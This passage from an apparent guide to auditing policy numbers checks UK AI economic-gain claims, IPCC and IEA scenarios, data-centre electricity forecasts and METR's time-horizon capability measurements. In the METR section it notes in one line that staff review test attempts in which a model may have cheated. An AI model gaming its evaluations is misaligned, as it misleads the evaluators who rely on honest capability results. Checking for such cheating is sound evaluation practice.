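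The speech gets the year wrong, and the year matters more than anything else in the sentence. DSIT's equations run to 2034, when the adoption adjustment reaches 100%. The explainer has no GVA baseline for that year, but the forecast behind it averages 1.7% growth a year, and four more years at that rate would bring GVA to about £3,038 billion. On that assumption, AI would add £121 billion in the slow case, £308 billion in the medium case and £409 billion in the rapid case. The last figure is close to Google's £400 billion, almost certainly by coincidence. So by the mid-2030s, the £140 billion that Reeves presented as the top of the range would be close to the bottom.

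The speechwriters' mistake therefore made AI look less valuable than it does in the ministry's own model, so an audit can uncover understatement as well as exaggeration. They may have carried the OECD's "next decade" over into the following sentence. The words "up to" make the claim wrong, even though a gain reached in 2030 has also been reached "by 2035", because the modelled gain is well above £140 billion by 2035.

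### An estimate of opportunity

Readers sometimes mistake an estimate of what is possible for a forecast of what will happen. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimated that "full potential digitisation" of public services could bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4 to 7% of public sector spending.

£45 billion can't be both 4% and 7% of the same total. If it is 4%, the total is about £1.1 trillion and 7% is about £79 billion, so £45 billion would be the bottom of a range. Yet by June 2025 a minister was describing it as "up to £45 billion", in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament as *Digital Technology* (2025). The wording had changed from "over" to "up to", as it had for the £400 billion figure.

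The review has no breakdown next to the figure, but the government gave one to the House of Lords in April 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) lists £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. According to UK Parliament, officials estimated the £36 billion by analysing 350,000 roles using civil service data and scaling the savings up to the whole public sector. The most important assumption came out at a hearing that October, when Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told a witness that DSIT's method assumed 100% of routine tasks would be automated (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

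Because of that assumption, the £45 billion is a potential saving rather than a forecast. To turn it into a forecast, someone would have to estimate how many of those tasks departments will automate, by when and at what cost. If they automated half, and the savings fell in proportion, the £36 billion would become £18 billion and the total about £28 billion, before subtracting the cost of the technology. In its April answer, the government described the necessary investment only as "substantial".

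Baroness Lloyd, answering for DSIT in May 2026, called the £36 billion figure "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2026). She also told the Lords that AI could reduce "baseline spend" by 31%, which is easier to misread. If the 31% comes from the same calculation as the £36 billion, the baseline is about £116 billion, or roughly a tenth of public spending. Dropping the word "baseline" would then make a saving of a few per cent of public spending look like nearly a third.

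The Treasury left the £45 billion out of the 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. When asked why, its chief secretary, Darren Jones, called the sum "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, was less careful. Civil Service World's *DSIT previews 'Humphrey' AI package for civil servants in £45bn productivity drive* quotes him promising "a £45bn jackpot for the public sector if we get technology adoption right". He added that this was twice the size of the "black hole" the government had faced when it took office. The first claim is supported but missing a qualification. Kyle made the figure conditional on adoption, but "jackpot" suggests cash, and the review's total includes productivity benefits. The comparison with a budget shortfall is not supported,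 because a productivity gain may not free up any money, as when a hospital treats more patients with the same staff.

Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, made a similar point at the October hearing. He argued that saving £45 billion in cash would require deep cuts to staff or investment, while service improvements of the same value would be more achievable. He preferred the £8 or £9 billion of efficiency savings in departments' own published plans. Those savings are much closer to a commitment, but they include measures such as reducing staff sickness, so nobody can use them to score the £45 billion. A footnote near a number also sometimes supports a different claim. Davies had followed the only reference near the £45 billion in the review, and found that it supports the statement that public sector productivity has fallen.

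Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, called the estimate's method "perfectly good" but also "a guess", according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) counted the claim as hype. An auditor who checks only whether the source supports the claim can be less harsh than the committee, because the review contains both "could" and "full potential", and a document that repeats those words has quoted it fairly. The calculation is harder to defend. In April 2025 the government promised to publish a more detailed method online. When asked a month later for the full breakdown by department, it referred back to the review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025).

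### The IMF's 1.5 points and the £47 billion

The government had used another figure in January 2025, when it launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan with the press release *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025). As Computer Weekly reported the claim, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that AI, "if fully embraced", can raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year, and the gains could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade.

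The 1.5% figure is easily traced to Bloomberg News' *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024), which reported from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* that AI would raise UK productivity by 0.9% to 1.5% a year and could make the economy as much as 16% larger. Growth of 1.5% a year compounds to 16.1% over ten years, which matches the 16%. The government correctly presents 1.5% as the maximum by writing "as much as", but it omits the 0.9% minimum, which is a mild case of a missing qualification.

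The £47 billion figure is much harder to check. The wording leaves open whether the IMF calculated it. The Digital Insider's *UK Government signs off sweeping AI action plan* attributes it to "Treasury calculations", but those calculations don't seem to be public, so the verdict has to be "untraceable".

The Treasury may have reached £47 billion by dividing the final year's gain by ten. With DSIT's later baseline, an extra 1.5% a year would make the economy about £488 billion larger in 2034, and a tenth of that is £49 billion, which is close to the published figure. If the Treasury did this, £47 billion is the average amount by which the gain grows each year. The gain itself would average about £250 billion a year, five times as much. The phrase "an average £47bn each year" appears to describe the gain itself, so the government may have understated its own claim.

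The IMF's economists have since published much lower figures. Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, cite an estimate that AI will raise the UK's total factor productivity by 0.1 to 0.5% a year. Total factor productivity compares output with labour and capital together, so it isn't directly comparable with labour productivity. BCG multiplies total factor productivity gains by about 1.75 to convert them to labour productivity gains. On that basis, the top of the new range would be just below 0.9%, about the bottom of the old one. Bellon and colleagues also report that studies of AI's total effect over a decade range from below 1% to 35%. The date test should therefore include a search for newer work by the same organisation, because citing the 1.5% figure today would represent the IMF's 2024 work accurately but give a poor idea of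 what its staff write now.

### Can a speech carry every caveat?

Ministers and their speechwriters can reasonably object that they can't read out scenario names and footnotes in a speech, and that most listeners understand that "could" and "up to" introduce a rough figure. An auditor who marks down every missing detail will also make the serious complaints hard to find in a long list.

Omissions can be sorted by putting the missing words back and checking whether the number, or a decision that depends on it, changes. Replacing "economic output" with "GVA" changes almost nothing. Adding "highly uncertain" makes the sentence more accurate but doesn't change the figure. Adding the slow case to "up to £140 billion" introduces a figure 60% lower. Correcting 2035 to 2030 matters more, because the rapid case nearly triples in the four years after 2030. Specifying whether a sum is annual or a ten-year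 total can change its meaning by a factor of five or more, as it did for BCG's £400 billion. If "potential" is restored to the £45 billion, a finance ministry would know not to spend it.

Misattribution is less clear-cut, since correcting the name doesn't change the number. But listeners give more weight to an outside body than to a ministry that is promoting AI adoption, so "the OECD estimates" makes DSIT's arithmetic seem more credible. A speechwriter can fix this by changing "the OECD estimates" to "we estimate".

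Correcting a claim doesn't always make it longer, so brevity is a weaker excuse for inaccuracy than it seems. Reeves's sentence about the £140 billion has 13 words, as does "We estimate that could mean £55 to £140 billion a year by 2030", which corrects the author, the range, the unit and the date.

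## How are numbers from climate and energy scenarios audited?

The UK government published the calculations behind its £55 to £140 billion range a few months after a minister quoted it in Parliament. Climate and energy bodies usually publish their calculations with their results, because governments have based expensive decisions on their scenarios for decades and opponents have checked them closely. An auditor of AI policy can adopt much of this practice. One common AI number, the electricity that data centres will use, originally comes from an energy scenario.

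### Named cases and traceable accounts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, builds its annual *World Energy Outlook* around three scenarios, none of which is a forecast. *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026) gives the current definitions. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies that are in law or in force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force. The net-zero scenario starts from a target of 1.5°C of warming in 2100 and works backwards to what the energy system would have to do. The agency also publishes its model documentation and results tables, so a reader can see which assumptions differ between scenarios.

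The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, collects scenarios from many research teams instead of running its own model. For its latest assessment, an institute in Austria hosted a public database of these scenarios, 1,202 of which had enough detail for the IPCC to estimate the resulting warming. Anyone can use the database to look up the coal use or population behind a line on a chart.

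A **traceable account** is a written explanation of how the authors got from the research to a sentence in a summary, and of how sure they are. Each chapter of the US National Climate Assessment ends with traceable accounts that describe the evidence, the remaining uncertainties and the reasons for the confidence rating. IPCC authors put section numbers in curly brackets after each paragraph of a summary, and they use words with fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. Readers need the section numbers to find the evidence in the full reports. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, notes that two of the main reports in the last round exceed 2,000 pages and another exceeds 3,000, and that evidence left out of the summaries is hard to find.

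For example, the IPCC's 2021 summary gives very likely ranges for warming by the end of the century of 3.3 to 5.7°C in the scenario with the highest emissions and 1.0 to 1.8°C in the one with the lowest, and cites chapter 4. If a minister announced "5.7 degrees of warming", an auditor could show in a few minutes that the figure was the top of the range for the highest-emissions scenario.

### The Himalayan glaciers and 2035

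The IPCC was less careful with its sources in 2007. The Asia chapter of that year's report on climate impacts said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" if warming continued at the current rate, and that their total area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by then. It cited a 2005 report by WWF, a conservation charity.

WWF took the date from a 1999 article in New Scientist, whose reporter got it from an interview with an Indian glaciologist, Syed Hasnain. No published research supported it. The two areas came from a 1996 UNESCO report by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov. He was describing all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, and his date was 2350. Graham Cogley, a glaciologist in Canada, and three colleagues traced the figures to these sources in a letter to Science in January 2010. Press Herald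 reported that Dutch investigators also traced the error partly to a report about 2350.

A reader could have caught the problem without finding any of these documents. The section predicted both that the glaciers would disappear and that they would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, which is a contradiction. It also put the area of the Himalayan glaciers at about three million hectares, or 30,000 square kilometres, so the starting figure of 500,000 was about 17 times too large. A nearby table listed the Pindari glacier as retreating 2,840 metres over 121 years, at a rate of 135 metres a year. The correct rate is about 23 metres a year, and the error apparently came from dividing by 21 instead of 121.

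Some reviewers objected. Hayley Fowler, a British climate scientist, pointed to research suggesting that large glaciers in the western part of the region were growing, and the authors replied that they could not get hold of it. When the Japanese government asked how certain the statement was, the authors answered that they had made appropriate revisions, but the claim stayed in. It attracted little attention until late 2009, when an Indian government paper disputed that the glaciers were retreating unusually fast and journalists began looking for the source of the date. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

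The date never appeared in the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, so an audit that checked only headline statements would have missed the IPCC's most famous mistake.

### The Dutch audit

On 28 January 2010, the Dutch parliament asked for an investigation of an IPCC report, partly because it wrongly stated that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The correct figure is 26%, and rivers could flood another 29%. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) had supplied the wrong text, and its director, Maarten Hajer, told reporters that somebody had merged the two figures while shortening a long document. PBL also carried out the investigation, published as *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010). Because PBL was involved in the error and had contributed authors to earlier IPCC reports, the Dutch academy of sciences supervised the audit.

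The analysts chose 32 statements about regional impacts from a table in the IPCC's highest-level summary, four for each of eight regions. They traced each one through the longer summaries to the underlying chapter, then to the literature cited there, and sometimes to that literature's own sources. They judged the statements by what scientists knew in early 2007 and did not redo the science. IPCC authors commented on the draft findings. PBL also opened a website where Dutch experts could report mistakes, but only two of the 40 submissions qualified.

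PBL's analysts worked out their categories during the audit. They separated errors, which need a published correction, from comments, which are criticisms of how well a statement is supported. The categories fit AI policy fairly well:

| PBL's class | Meaning | A similar case in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Inaccurate statement | Reeves's date of 2035 for the £140 billion |
| E2 | Inaccurate reference | The Action Plan's wrong year for Google's report |
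| C1 | Effect credited to one cause without good evidence | Carney crediting AI with the whole digital sector's output |
| C2 | Generalisation from too few cases | American job data applied to British workers |
| C3 | Expert judgement with no visible reasoning | The missing steps behind the £400 billion |
| C4 | Summary and main text disagree | Canada's 12%, dated correctly once and then called "today" |
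| C5 | Reference that nobody can find | The "Treasury calculations" behind the £47 billion |
| C6 | Unreviewed source used although a reviewed one exists | No clear case so far |
| C7 | New statement added after the last review | No equivalent, since speeches have no outside review |

They also divided E1 into mistakes that a published correction can fix, like the Dutch 55% figure, and mistakes that require reassessing the evidence, like the glacier claim.

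PBL found no significant error in the 32 statements. One contained a small inaccuracy: the number of Africans that climate change would expose to greater water stress by 2020 should have been 90 to 220 million instead of 75 to 250 million. The analysts could not sufficiently trace information in seven of the statements (22%). Those seven may still be correct, and PBL allows that the authors may have had good reasons that they didn't write down.

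PBL found another significant error in the Africa chapter, which projected a 50 to 60% fall in the productivity of anchovy fisheries off the west coast. The research it cited had found a 50 to 60% fall in extreme winds and turbulence in the water, and nobody had quantified the effects on the anchovies. The number was copied correctly, so a search for "50 to 60%" in the source would have seemed to confirm the projection.

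The audit also found a problem that checking statements one at a time would miss. The IPCC's authors had filled the table almost entirely with harmful effects because they considered these the most relevant to policymakers. PBL agreed that governments need to know what could go wrong, but objected that the authors had not explained their choice. It recommended that the next report list the full range of effects and the worst risks separately. An auditor of an AI strategy can make the same check by listing the source's main findings and marking which ones the government used, because each claim may be accurate even if the strategy quotes every gain and no loss.

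The IPCC responded that the audit confirmed its key conclusions, according to IISD (2010), but the BBC's *Dutch review backs UN climate panel report* noted that the audit did not fully clear the panel.

The InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures that August. It recommended giving review editors more power to make authors answer serious comments, which might have stopped the glacier claim. It also asked for clearer rules on unpublished sources, and for lead authors to provide a traceable account of every confidence rating. The IPCC added the requirement for traceable accounts to its guidance for the next assessment.

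### Is RCP8.5 "business as usual"?

Sometimes people dispute what to call a scenario even when the number and the scenario are both cited correctly. RCP8.5 is a pathway in which the extra heating from greenhouse gases reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. It is the highest of four pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2010, and it leads to more than 4°C of warming. Many researchers and officials came to call it "business as usual", which made the damage estimated under it seem almost like a forecast.

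In Nature in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized the use of "business as usual" as a label for RCP8.5. The scenario requires coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which would exceed some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought about 3°C of warming was more likely under the policies of the time. The IEA's latest outlook is consistent with their view. Evans reports that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025 and that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming.

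Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway that same year, noting that total emissions between 2005 and 2020 had matched it to within 1%. They judged it the best match to stated policies through mid-century. Defenders also argue that thawing permafrost and other feedbacks could raise concentrations even if people emit less. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on including land-use emissions, which are very uncertain, and that energy emissions were heading well below the pathway.

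An auditor can check whether RCP8.5 was fairly labelled "business as usual" without deciding whose projection for 2100 is right. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who published RCP8.5 in 2011, described it as a kind of business as usual with a large population, slow income growth and little improvement in energy efficiency. In 2014 the IPCC put scenarios without additional climate policy between RCP8.5 and the next pathway down, RCP6.0. So "a high business-as-usual case" was a fair description at the time, while "business as usual" was supported but lacked a qualification. The label is harder to defend now. IPCC authors wrote in 2021 that recent developments in energy had made such high emissions unlikely, and in 2025 an American executive order on scientific standards singled out RCP8.5 for criticism. Researchers can still use it to test how a flood barrier would perform in extreme conditions,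 provided that they describe the scenario as extreme.

### Scoring the procedure instead of the claim

In *Global warming*, the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2007) used 140 principles of good forecasting to audit the chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report that evaluates climate models. They found enough information to judge 89 of the principles and concluded that the IPCC had violated 72 of those, or 81%. They also found no references to the main literature on forecasting methods. They considered the IPCC's results to be scientists' opinions in mathematical form, and thought a claim that the Earth would warm was no more credible than a claim that it would cool.

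Climate scientists rejected the standard, whose principles had come largely from studies of business, economics and human judgement, where forecasters often extrapolate from past data. Climate models calculate the effects of known physics, such as the absorption of heat by carbon dioxide. Kevin Trenberth, a lead author of the IPCC report, had also written that the IPCC makes no predictions, only "what if" projections. Green and Armstrong reasonably answered that governments were using the projections as forecasts, whatever the IPCC called them.

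Their method can expose a careless procedure, such as a forecaster never comparing old forecasts with results. But a score of 72 violations is little evidence of whether a particular number is right, especially if the scorer and the forecaster disagree about which principles apply. The PBL analysts, by contrast, reported that they and the IPCC's authors largely agreed on what counted as an error, because both could look at the same page. Later temperatures have also gone against the claim about cooling, since the ten years to 2024 were the warmest on record.

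### 12% of American electricity

In December 2024 the US Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres would use 6.7 to 12% of American electricity in 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. News outlets mostly emphasised the top of the range. Reuters' *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says* (2024) gives the figure as "as much as 12%". RTO Insider's *Berkeley Lab: Data Centers Could Need 12% of US Power by 2028* puts the top figure in the headline and the range in a caption. By 2026, E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* gave only the 12% figure, qualified with "could".

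The department's press release, in the version that Berkeley Lab adapted, says that data centre "load growth" will "double or triple by 2028". The writers must have meant the load itself, which was 176 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2023. The laboratory's range for 2028 was 325 to 580 TWh, or 1.8 to 3.3 times as much. These figures support the release if it is read that way, and "double or triple" gives a better idea of the range than the 12% does.

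The newest edition of the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 12% figure, the previous edition's upper bound, assumed the highest value for every input at once. The lower bound assumed the lowest values. The previous edition gave no central estimate, but the new one includes a Reference Case of 464 TWh for 2028. This is a fifth below the old maximum and roughly 9 to 10% of American electricity, depending on the forecast of total demand.

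The Reference Case for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity. The 12% in "data centres will use 12% of US electricity" was therefore the top of a range for 2028 and is now a rounded central estimate for 2030. Anyone who repeats the claim with the 2028 date is still quoting the top of the range, and citing the new report to defend it gets the year wrong, but an audit that only searched for "12%" would miss both problems.

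| First source | Place and year | Lowest | Central | Highest | Single figure in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, 2024 | US, 2028 | 6.7% | None | 12% | 12% |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | US, 2030 | 9.5% | 11.8% | 15.3% | 11.8% |
| IEA, 2025 | World, 2030 | Not quoted | 945 TWh | About 1,250 TWh | 945 TWh |
| IEA, 2025 | World, 2035 | 700 TWh | 1,200 TWh | 1,700 TWh | 1,200 TWh |
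| IEA, November 2026 | World, 2030 | Not quoted | 1,000 TWh | Not quoted | 1,000 TWh |

Smith and colleagues calculate electricity use by estimating how many servers companies have bought and how long each one lasts, multiplying by the power each draws, and adding cooling and other overheads. Then they change one group of inputs at a time. Shipping 15% fewer AI chips lowers the 2030 figure to 578 TWh. Cutting the chips' working life from five years to four lowers it to 590 TWh, and shipping 15% more custom-designed chips raises it to 664 TWh. Assuming that servers answering users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle has the largest effect, raising the figure to 782 TWh. To get the outer limits of 521 and 843 TWh, they combine all the changes that push the figure in the same direction and make two of the inputs more extreme. They call this a "stress test" and think it unlikely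 that all the changes would happen in the same direction at once.

The IEA's 2025 central estimate for American data centres in 2030 was about 430 TWh, which is below the laboratory's lowest case. Smith and colleagues describe the two methods as broadly consistent and attribute the gap to different forecasts of chip shipments. These forecasts are uncertain, and newer ones have cut the number of AI chips expected in 2030 by as much as half, though each chip is more powerful. The laboratory also leaves out technological breakthroughs, new regulation and shortages of grid power. A document that presents the laboratory's range as the full uncertainty therefore understates the uncertainty.

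A percentage also depends on a forecast of everyone else's electricity use. Smith and colleagues use a forecast from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid. It implies that demand outside data centres will grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030. If that demand stayed flat, the same 649 TWh would be 14.3% of the total instead of 11.8%. Differences in this forecast also explain why *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, has a higher top percentage than the laboratory but a lower top figure in TWh. It puts data centres at 9 to 17% of American electricity in 2030, compared with the laboratory's top estimate of 15.3%, but its own top estimate is about 800 TWh, compared with the laboratory's 843 TWh. An auditor comparing the two should use terawatt-hours.

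Readers can also mistake grid connection capacity for average demand. Smith and colleagues convert 649 TWh into 148 gigawatts of grid connections. Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 gigawatts, which they double because data centres use only about half of the capacity they request. A planner who treated 148 gigawatts as average demand would build for twice as much electricity as the scenario contains.

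### The IEA's figures for 2030 and 2035

In April 2025, the IEA published four cases for global electricity use by data centres. The Base Case is the central projection. In Lift-Off, companies adopt AI faster and supply bottlenecks ease. In High Efficiency, chips and software need less power, and in Headwinds, adoption slows and local obstacles delay construction. Data centres use 945 TWh in 2030 in the Base Case, up from 415 TWh in 2024, while in Lift-Off their use triples. For 2035, the IEA gives about 1,200 TWh in the Base Case, and *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh across the cases. A government that quotes only 1,200 TWh leaves out possible outcomes about 42% lower and higher.

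The IEA has updated its 2030 figure twice in 2026. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centre electricity use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The agency now considers a much faster rise before 2030 less likely than it did, because memory chips, grid connections and electrical equipment are scarce. It sees a chance of higher demand after 2030, so the upper end of its 2025 range for 2035 looks slightly outdated. In November, the *World Energy Outlook* raised the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh.

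That last number belongs to the Stated Policies Scenario. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) names the scenario in the body, but its opening summary turns the projection into an expectation, stating that electricity use "is expected to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours". This does limited harm here because the agency uses the scenario as a middle path, but the same wording would be badly wrong for a number from the net-zero scenario. The scenario's name can also mislead, because it suggests that energy policy determines the result, whereas the supply of chips and power equipment probably matters more for data centres up to 2030.

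Mistakes about what a number measures are more serious. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* attributes 3% of the world's electricity use in 2030 to "AI data centres", but the 3% is for all data centres. In the IEA's 2026 update, centres built mainly for AI use about 465 of the 950 TWh, so their share is about half as large. The DeepLearning.AI article describes the 945 TWh as 2.5% of current global energy consumption, and RTO Insider's caption turns the Berkeley range into a share of "all energy demand". Both are shares of electricity. Total energy use also includes the fuel burned directly in cars, boilers and furnaces, so 945 TWh is less than 1% of it.

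## What does a capability measurement allow a policy document to say?

A capability estimate describes a test that testers have already run, so it should be easier to check than an energy scenario, which describes future years. In one respect it is, because the model either passed or it didn't. Problems arise when a policy document turns the result into a claim about what "AI" can do, because the testers used particular models, tasks and settings, and changing any of these can change the result severalfold.

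The best-known capability estimate is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because scores on ordinary AI tests are hard to relate to the real world, whereas most people have some idea of what an hour's work is. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls METR's chart of time horizons a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of research on AI's capabilities and risks. Many officials have therefore probably seen the number in someone else's summary, without METR's explanation.

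### How METR measures it

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. Its 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours, whereas the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate.

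The next step is elicitation, in which testers use prompts, tools, reasoning settings and a computing budget to draw out a model's performance. METR's staff connect the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model about six to eight times on every task in a larger set. A program marks each attempt pass or fail. Staff review attempts in which the model may have cheated and check that its computing budget was large enough.

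The last step is to fit a curve. Models usually pass short tasks and fail long ones, and METR describes the change between the two with this equation:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR explains in a note on its modelling that it chooses the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks count for less, so a family of 16 variations on one problem has the weight of four separate tasks.

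Rearranging the equation gives the time horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50%, the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is simply h.

### From 50% to 99%

Suppose a model has a horizon of 161 minutes at 50% and 31 minutes at 80%. At 80% the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, so 31 = 161 × 0.25^(1/β). Dividing both sides by 161 and taking logarithms gives 1/β = 1.19, so β is about 0.84. At 99% the bracket is 1/99, and the horizon is 0.68 minutes, or 41 seconds.

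The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's time horizons for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The same calculation for this real model gives a β of about 0.58, so its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer.

| Success rate | Model in the example | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 161 minutes | 289 minutes |
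| 80% | 31 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 41 seconds | 7 seconds |

Claude Opus 4.5 has a much longer time horizon at a 50% success rate, but on these curves the other model is ahead at any success rate above about 75%. A document that calls one of them more capable has to specify how often the work must succeed. A 50% success rate may be fine for a first draft that somebody will check, but it is too low for running a payroll.

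The 90%, 95% and 99% rows are calculated, and METR has not measured any of them. One of the researchers behind the time horizon, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Almost all of those tasks would have to be free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero. An auditor can use the 41-second figure to show that a 50% horizon implies very little about reliable work, but shouldn't quote it as a finding.

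Even the 80% figure is less reliable than it looks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on hard tasks affect the estimate for easy ones. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, by changing its results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The curve became steeper because a few failures on easy tasks were no longer flattening it.

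### What the figure does not mean

METR publishes a long list of misreadings. The table applies this list to sentences a policy document might contain about Claude Opus 4.5, using the same verdicts as for the economic claims.

| Sentence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours | Supported | Keeps the success rate, the subject and the human comparison |
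| It can do five-hour tasks | Supported but missing a qualification | Omits the 50% and the kind of task |
| It can work on its own for five hours | Contradicted | The hours are a person's, and models usually finish several times faster |
| It can do five hours of an employee's work | Contradicted | The human testers were new to the task, like freelancers, while an employee knows the project |
| Firms can hand it any task under five hours | Contradicted | Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more |
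| It can do five-hour tasks in most office jobs | Not supported | METR tested little besides software, machine learning and cybersecurity |

Of these, the subject matters most, because changing it can greatly shorten the horizon. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon would become three to seven minutes. The METR researcher estimates that another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

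Many readers are also unsure whether 50% means that a model can do half of the tasks or that it has an even chance on each. METR's answer is somewhere in between. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passes about a third, always fails about a third, and sometimes passes the rest. Its success rate on the particular job a government department has in mind could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%.

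Repeating a task does not make it longer in METR's sense. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. A long task is more like tracking down a fault in a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem.

### The error bars

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher who listed the misreadings insists that METR is serious about those error bars, and admits having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, Ajeya Cotra of METR reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

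METR calculates these intervals by drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own results, many times over, and fitting a new curve each time. The intervals therefore show how much the answer depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. They leave out the choices that METR made in its analysis, some of which it has tested separately:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
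|---|---|---|
| A different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | Little change for most models, 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0 to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher, but anything from 0 to 50% |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent models | Less effect |

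Most of these alternatives keep the estimate inside its interval. But nearly all lower the strongest models' 50% horizon, so METR's published figures for those models are probably somewhat high. METR also thinks its task lengths overestimate how long an expert would need, because the people it timed had little context.

METR has also corrected a mistake. Until 3 March 2026 its software penalized steep curves, a technique called regularization, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizon by up to 20% for the strongest models and changed it less for weaker ones. A report from February 2026 and another from April could therefore both quote METR accurately for the same model and differ by as much as a fifth. METR logs such changes on its results page, so an auditor should note when the policy document's writers took the figure and check that date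 against the log before calling a mismatch an error.

By May, the best models were approaching the limit of what the suite could measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026) had warned in April, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

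### How few tasks decide an estimate

The 228 tasks are unevenly distributed by length. Sixty-six take a person seconds and are almost useless for measuring a model with a horizon of several hours. Another 31 take eight hours or more, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only five of those have a measured human time. The rest have estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 16 hours could therefore be a four-hour task.

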